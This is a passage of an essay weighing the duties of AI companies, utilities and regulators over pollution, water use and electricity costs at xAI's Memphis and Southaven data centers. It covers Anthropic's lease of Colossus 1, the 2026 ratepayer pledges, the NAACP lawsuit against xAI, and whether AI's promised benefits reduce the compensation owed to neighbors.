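A company that causes harm through its own activities should stop the harm and help repair it. A company that contributes to harm, for instance by pushing a supplier into it, should stop contributing, help with repair, and use its influence over the others involved. If a company is only linked to the harm through a business relationship, it should use its influence to reduce the harm, but it doesn't have to pay for repair. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship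 if that fails.

The UN human rights office's guidance gives the example of a buyer that changes an order at the last minute without moving the deadline, so the supplier breaks labor standards to finish in time. An AI developer could do the same by demanding hundreds of megawatts sooner than any utility can deliver them, knowing that the data center's owner will turn to unpermitted turbines. The comparison fits Colossus 2 better than Colossus 1. At Colossus 2, all the power came from turbines and Anthropic added to the load. Anthropic wanted the capacity at Colossus 1 within a month, but that site already had a grid connection.

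At Colossus 1, Anthropic's obligation differs from one harm to another. SpaceX alone decided to delay the water plant, before the lease, which suggests that Anthropic is only linked to that decision. But the cooling towers evaporate water to remove heat from processors that Anthropic is using. If withdrawing that water leaves other people short, Anthropic contributes to the shortage and owes part of the repair. Residents would still have to show that they are worse off.

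A company can also move from one category to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that if a bank knows about harm linked to a client and over time takes no reasonable steps to reduce it, the bank may come to be contributing to that harm. The same reasoning applies to a tenant. The delay to the water plant was public before the lease began, so Anthropic can't claim it didn't know, and its position weakens the longer it uses the site without trying to get the plant built.

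The 90-day notice period gives Anthropic some influence, but leaving might achieve little if another AI developer took over the processors the next week. A tenant could do more by staying and paying part of its rent into a separate account until SpaceX finishes the plant. *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, a post on the blog 512 Pixels, concludes that reviving the plant is the only meaningful environmental step Anthropic can take there. SpaceX would have to agree to this arrangement for the rent, and a tenant is most likely to get such a term before it signs.

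### Whether a tenant inherits old debts

A company that rents a data center doesn't owe compensation for harm caused by whoever ran it before. Anthropic had no part in running Colossus 1 in 2024 or 2025, so it has no duty to compensate people for the pollution they breathed then. SpaceX's position is different because it bought xAI itself, and a company keeps its debts when its owner or name changes.

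How much SpaceX owes for those years is hard to establish. Research that TIME magazine commissioned found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide rose 79 percent immediately around the site and 9 percent in Boxtown, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable*, an advocacy page. A study for the city found no elevated pollution, but lawyers for the objectors pointed out that it didn't measure ozone. Changes in peaks reveal less about health than changes in averages. Neither result shows how many people fell ill.

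A tenant's responsibility changes if the harm continues after it moves in. American law on contaminated land can make a new owner pay to clean up waste that someone else buried, partly because the waste still threatens people and the new owner controls the land. The law protects many buyers and tenants who investigated the site first and took reasonable care. This comparison suggests that a tenant should find out what harm is continuing before it moves in, and accept a share of the responsibility for any that continues while it is there. It doesn't give Anthropic a duty to repair harm from exhaust emitted in 2024, because that exhaust has dispersed.

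### The utility, the regulator and the city

If a public body fails residents by taking a decision away from a company, the duty shifts toward the public body. If it instead fails to stop a company from doing harm the company could have avoided, the company keeps its duty and the public body has one too.

Electricity rates are the clearest example of the duty shifting from a company to a public body. If a regulator makes households pay for a data center's substation, only the regulator can correct the rates, so households should complain to it first. The data center's owner may still have to give up what it gained, particularly if it lobbied for the lower rate. The duty would also shift if grid operators ordered a data center to run on its diesel generators during an emergency to prevent blackouts elsewhere, and the public would then owe something to the people who breathed the exhaust.

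MLGW's slowness in supplying power didn't transfer any of xAI's duties to the utility. No company has a right to 150 megawatts on the date it prefers, and xAI could have waited. MLGW's handling of water is easier to criticize. Its chief executive described xAI in 2024 as "verbally on the hook" for the recycling plant and, two years later, told the city council that he had learned of the pause at the same time as everyone else. MLGW could have made recycling a written condition of serving such a large customer. Because it didn't, it has a duty to its other customers to insist on that condition when xAI next asks for more water or power.

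The Shelby County Health Department failed more seriously. In August 2024, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported that the turbines had no air permit. The department considered them exempt but, according to Pallone, never made clear which exemption applied. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* notes that federal policy had long required permits for such turbines.

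xAI can fairly say that it relied on the department. This may reduce the blame it deserves, but neither such reliance nor a permit cancels the duty to repair. xAI also knew better than the department how many turbines it had and what they emitted. A company would have a stronger excuse if it had given the regulator complete information, asked for a written ruling and followed it.

A regulator's own duty grows as it learns more. When Mississippi regulators agreed on July 30, 2026 to let 13 Southaven turbines run past the state's one-year limit, they already knew of the neighbors' complaints and the lawsuit. They therefore had more reason than Memphis's regulators had in 2024 to measure the pollution and protect the people nearby. American law often shields governments from claims over such decisions, so residents will usually have to seek payment from the companies.

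The city of Memphis had little formal say in whether xAI's Colossus 1 opened. ProPublica reports that government bodies and elected officials didn't have to review xAI's plans because the company didn't ask for tax incentives, and that some officials learned of the project from the news. A company should get credit for taking no public money, but it makes little sense for that to spare it scrutiny of its exhaust and water use. A project's size would be a better trigger for review.

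After public protests, Memphis reserved 25 percent of the property tax from SpaceX's facilities, up to $100 million in total, for projects within five miles of two of its sites. The mayor has announced $3.35 million for affected communities. This spending meets the city's own duty and doesn't reduce what SpaceX owes to anyone it has harmed. Only 1 percent of the money is for environmental work.

### What a promise adds

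A promise can create a duty where none existed. Households usually have no claim against a data center for raising the market price of electricity, but they gain one if its owner promises to cover the increase. A promise to repair pollution damage adds less, because the company already owes that. It can still help by setting an amount and a date, and by giving residents a commitment to cite when the company disputes the science.

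Promises also matter because other people act on them. Memphis officials prepared for a water plant that xAI had said it would build, and they might have demanded a contract without that promise. The city attorney conceded in 2026 that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership." American courts sometimes enforce an informal promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But a case is hard to win when the promise had no firm deadline, because the company can stop work and still say it intends to build, as xAI did when it posted that its plans for the plant "have not changed."

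Residents may still have a moral claim, because they tolerated a large industrial user of their aquifer partly on the understanding that it would soon switch to wastewater. Each delay prolongs the demand on their aquifer while saving the company money, at least for a time.

### The pledges of 2026

AI companies' most specific promises are about electricity bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised that its data centers wouldn't raise other customers' electricity prices. It said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving those sites, including new equipment. It also promised to replenish more water than it withdraws and not to ask for local property tax reductions.

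Anthropic followed on February 11, promising to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to bring new power plants online to match their electricity use. Where those plants aren't ready, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the increase. This goes further than cost causation requires, because it covers increases in market prices as well as equipment.

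Anthropic makes these promises "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. Its commitment is weaker where it leases capacity in existing data centers, because there it is only "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. Colossus 1 was an existing data center, so the weaker wording seems to apply. Yet when Anthropic announced the lease, it repeated its promise to cover price increases from "our data centers in the US" and did not say whether these included Colossus 1.

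A practical reason for the difference is that Anthropic planned to pay for grid upgrades through its own monthly electricity charges, but in a leased building the utility's customer is normally the owner. A tenant's effect on prices is also hard to define. Colossus 1 was already drawing power from the grid before Anthropic's lease. The lease might add nothing to anyone's bill if SpaceX would otherwise have used the site itself, but it would account for the site's whole effect on prices if the building would otherwise have been empty. Anthropic would have to choose one of these baselines before an expert could calculate what it owes. At least one cost at the site was already covered, because xAI was spending $35 million on a substation.

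On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) does not list Anthropic as a signatory. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for grid upgrades. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates and to pay for power and equipment even if they don't use the power. That last term addresses one of the largest risks to ratepayers, that a data center closes early. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) notes that the pledge contained no specific new policies to help the companies finance or build power projects.

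| Promise | Cost covered | Who measures it | Who can enforce it | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2026 | Cost of serving its data centers, including new equipment | Utilities and state regulators, when they set rates | Regulators, once the terms are in a tariff | Support for a higher rate for very large users in Wisconsin, but a rate proposal isn't proof that bills stayed down |
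| Anthropic, February 2026, data centers developed for it | Grid upgrades, new power and effects on market prices | Utilities, and experts working with Anthropic | Nobody outside the company, unless it signs contracts or tariffs | Its February and May announcements give no amounts paid |
| Anthropic, February 2026, leased capacity | Nothing definite | Not stated | Nobody | A restated promise in May that doesn't mention leased sites |
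| White House pledge, March 2026 | New power, grid upgrades and power that goes unused | Utilities and states, in separate negotiations | Nobody directly, since the pledge has no enforcement mechanism | Has to be checked contract by contract |

Microsoft's promise is the easiest to turn into law, because a state regulator can write it into a tariff that also binds Microsoft's competitors. Anthropic's promise covers the widest range of electricity costs but depends on calculations that outsiders can't yet check. Anthropic could publish its method and what it pays for each site, and let a consumer advocate choose the expert. For leased sites, it could require the owner to accept the same terms and adjust the rent to cover them.

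Promises about electricity bills don't cover exhaust. When xAI signed the White House pledge, it was already running Colossus 2 on its own turbines.

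## Whether the promised benefits of AI lower what is owed

AI developers hope that their models will cure diseases, raise incomes and make the countries that use them safer. If transformative AI did all this, billions of people would benefit for generations, whereas the exhaust from the Southaven turbines kills about four people a year. Compared with those gains, the local harms of a data center look small. Delaying construction to reduce them also looks harmful, because some people would die before a cure arrived.

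People cite AI's promised benefits to argue both that they justify building a data center that harms its neighbors and that they cancel what the company owes those neighbors. Even if the benefits justify building the data center, the company could still have a duty to repair the harm.

### Why large benefits don't cancel the debt

Suppose a data center brings the world $1 billion in benefits a year and does $49 million of damage, the estimate for the Southaven turbines. If nobody can prevent the damage, building the data center is plausibly justified. The people who gain could pay the full $49 million and keep $951 million, so the data center would still be worth building. The payment would take about 5 percent of the benefits, or about half a percent if the benefits were $10 billion. A company that expects its AI to do more good therefore has a weaker argument that repair would cost too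 much.

Feinberg's backpacker still had to pay for the cabin owner's furniture, although a life is worth far more. The United States treats vaccine injuries similarly. Vaccines save many more people than they hurt, yet someone with a serious injury from a covered vaccine can claim compensation from a federal fund. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

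To judge whether a data center benefits its neighbors, the right comparison is with a world that lacks only that data center. If AI is eventually worth $50,000 to every person and the site supplies a thousandth of that, a neighbor who loses $2,000 from its noise and exhaust gains only $50 from it. A company can argue that AI's benefits to each neighbor will far exceed the harm only if the world could not have had most of those benefits without the data center.

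Benefits can affect who should pay. Suppose a data center improves patients' health by $1 billion a year but earns its owner only $30 million. If the owner had to pay the neighbors $49 million for damage, it would close the site, and the patients would lose far more than the neighbors gained. The public should then cover part of the bill, for the same reason that public burdens should not fall on a few. The neighbors would still receive $49 million. SpaceX doesn't appear to need such help, since Anthropic's payments to it for computing capacity would cover a year of the estimated damage at Southaven in little more than a day.

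### NAACP v. xAI

Lawyers made the argument from AI's benefits in federal court in 2026. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch had sued xAI and a subsidiary in April, alleging that the companies had installed at least 27 turbines in Southaven without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), the NAACP had given notice of its claims in February, and its lawyers say xAI then added more turbines.

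Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, says the suit asks the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a single violation that lasts a year. That is close to the estimated health damage, but the money would go to the US Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that a judge could direct to projects that improve public health or the environment. The court can therefore rule on whether xAI may run the turbines without permits, but not on what the company owes each neighbor.

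#### The appeal to national security

On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the NAACP's suit as a plaintiff so that it could end the case (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The department argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to shut off power for AI that supports military operations.

Its main evidence was a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. In Operation Epic Fury, Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley warned that many of the Pentagon's tools would be severely impaired if shortages of energy or spare computing power kept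 it from using and upgrading Grok. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, added in a letter that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

The department argued to Judge Debra Brown that the executive branch decides when to enforce federal law and that a court shouldn't review its reasons. It did not ask her to weigh these benefits against the exhaust. Under its argument, an administration could end a citizens' pollution suit against any company, including one with no connection to AI or the military.

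#### What the court decided in October

On October 19 Judge Brown allowed the government to join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but refused to dismiss it. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act." Officials can block a citizens' suit by diligently pursuing their own case, but the EPA had brought none against xAI. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* notes that no court had adopted the government's central argument.

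Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that Brown called the national security rationale irrelevant to the government's motion. The judge was deciding who may end a lawsuit, so the ruling doesn't mean that Brown thought Grok unimportant to the military, or that the neighbors' health outweighed its importance. Four days after the ruling, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case. It asked Brown to declare that the suit can't proceed over the government's objection, so the dispute may yet reach a higher court.

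On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company had argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members. Brown held that the law gave the NAACP standing, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026).

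xAI had also pointed out that Mississippi's regulator told it in July 2025 that it needed no permits for mobile equipment. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of this view but held that the court wasn't bound by it, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains. The state's air plan follows federal definitions on this point, and by those definitions the turbines don't count as mobile.

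These rulings let the case continue, but they don't decide whether xAI broke the law or what penalty it would pay. As of October 24, Brown had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines during the case.

The benefits of AI could matter more to that request for an injunction, because judges usually weigh the harm to each side and the public interest before granting one. The NAACP argues in its brief, which Earthjustice (2026) filed with the request, that both factors favor an injunction. xAI and the government could cite the Pentagon declaration in response.

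Brown could also stop some of the turbines and leave others running. The fourteen with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced about a fifth of the plant's electricity from April to July but very little of its nitrogen oxides. If the military needs no more than a fifth of the site's power, those fourteen could supply it. They would not be enough if upgrading Grok for the military required the whole data center at once, and the department's memorandum doesn't specify how much of the site military work uses.

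### Who gains, and how certain the gains are

Many of AI's benefits reach only some people, although the argument from benefits assumes they reach everyone. SpaceX's investors gain from the company's profits, and customers gain from models they can afford to use. Fast targeting helps only one side in a war. If it makes Americans safer, people in the Southaven pollution hotspot benefit too, but they are only about one in 2,900 Americans. Even if the national benefit were shared equally, they would get a tiny part of it, while bearing much more than an equal share of the local costs.

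Medical discoveries made with AI, such as new drugs, could help people who have never used a chatbot. But whether a drug reaches them depends on its price and their access to doctors, and a data center doesn't improve that access.

AI already helps people write software and do research, but its largest promised benefits, such as cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth, were still forecasts in late 2026. A model might identify a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to test it on patients.

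An uncertain benefit can be a good reason to build. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion gain is worth $100 million on average, about twice the yearly damage at Southaven. But the neighbors can't use that chance to pay for a child's asthma medicine. If the company owes them nothing because it expects benefits that then never arrive, the neighbors bear the loss. The company and its investors should bear it instead, because they chose to take the risk and would keep most of the profit.

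### Whether the benefits require this site

AI as a whole may be enormously valuable even if one data center adds little to that value, so the government's case depends on what the Pentagon would lose without the Southaven turbines.

The military had suppliers other than xAI. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The government then narrowed its own options in February and March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind those actions as "slim." If capable models are scarce partly because the government excluded a supplier, that scarcity is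 a weak reason to make people in Memphis and Southaven breathe more exhaust.

The Pentagon can reasonably reply that it wants several suppliers, so that one company's failure or refusal doesn't leave it without AI. Grok would then have value even if a rival could do every task it performs. But the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites reports that a classified National Security Agency review found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't have. Outsiders can't check a classified review, so these reports are a reason to question the benefit but don't prove that there is none.

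SpaceX's own decisions also make the shortage of computing power look less severe. In May 2026, a month before the government warned about limits on spare capacity, the company leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 processors, to Anthropic. SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Moving Grok there might take time, and the military might need the newer processors at Colossus 2. Still, SpaceX could consider reclaiming Colossus 1 before relying on unpermitted turbines.

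The turbines are also temporary. The companies began installing them in August 2025. Mississippi approved air permits for a permanent plant on the site in March 2026, and xAI expected to finish the plant early in 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The benefit to weigh against the turbines' exhaust is therefore what the site achieves in about a year and a half, plus any lasting advantage from starting early.

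Some of that advantage is commercial. The engineering professor Costa Samaras explains in Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that companies build as fast as possible because they lose potential revenue every day they aren't online. That loss matters to a company, but it isn't the same as a delayed cure.

### The best case for urgency

Suppose AI will eventually help researchers find a cure that saves 10,000 lives a year. A data center that brings the cure forward by one week saves about 190 people. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of doing so, it still saves nearly ten lives on average, more than twice as many as pollution from the Southaven turbines kills in a year. Delaying a data center for several years until it gets a grid connection could therefore lead to far more deaths than its exhaust would.

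If every developer waited for the grid, the combined delay might be long, even if each developer's own delay made little difference. Competition with a hostile country strengthens the case for not waiting, because a lead of a few months in military AI might decide a conflict, and no later payment could undo a defeat.

These are serious reasons to build quickly, and in a real emergency they might justify running turbines before a regulator has finished its review. They don't justify harm that the company could avoid without losing the benefit. Waiting for SCR equipment might delay a project if it is scarce, but the company could start with the turbines that have it and add it to the others as it arrives. It could also run its cleanest turbines first, which requires no new equipment.

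Urgency is an even weaker reason not to pay. A company can send money to a health fund while its processors keep running, so compensating the neighbors doesn't delay a cure. If working out each person's loss takes years, the company can make a first payment now and correct the amount later. A government that thinks the project is vital to the country can pay the neighbors itself and recover the money from the company.

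### If AI does great harm instead

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Anyone who credits a data center with possible cures must also count this danger. Building faster could then do more harm than good. Suppose getting transformative AI a year sooner is worth $1 trillion, but the rush raises the chance of a $200 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected loss from the added risk is $2 trillion, which is more than the gain, so it would be better to wait. Nobody knows the real figures, though, and a cautious country that waits might let a reckless one take the lead.

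This danger matters to whether anyone should build such systems and how fast. It doesn't give host communities a special claim to compensation, because a family beside the turbines in Southaven faces the same risk from a dangerous model as a family in Oregon. Paying the neighbors in full also wouldn't make the model safer. They would have a special claim only if the danger came from the site itself, for example if an enemy might attack the data center because the military relies on it.
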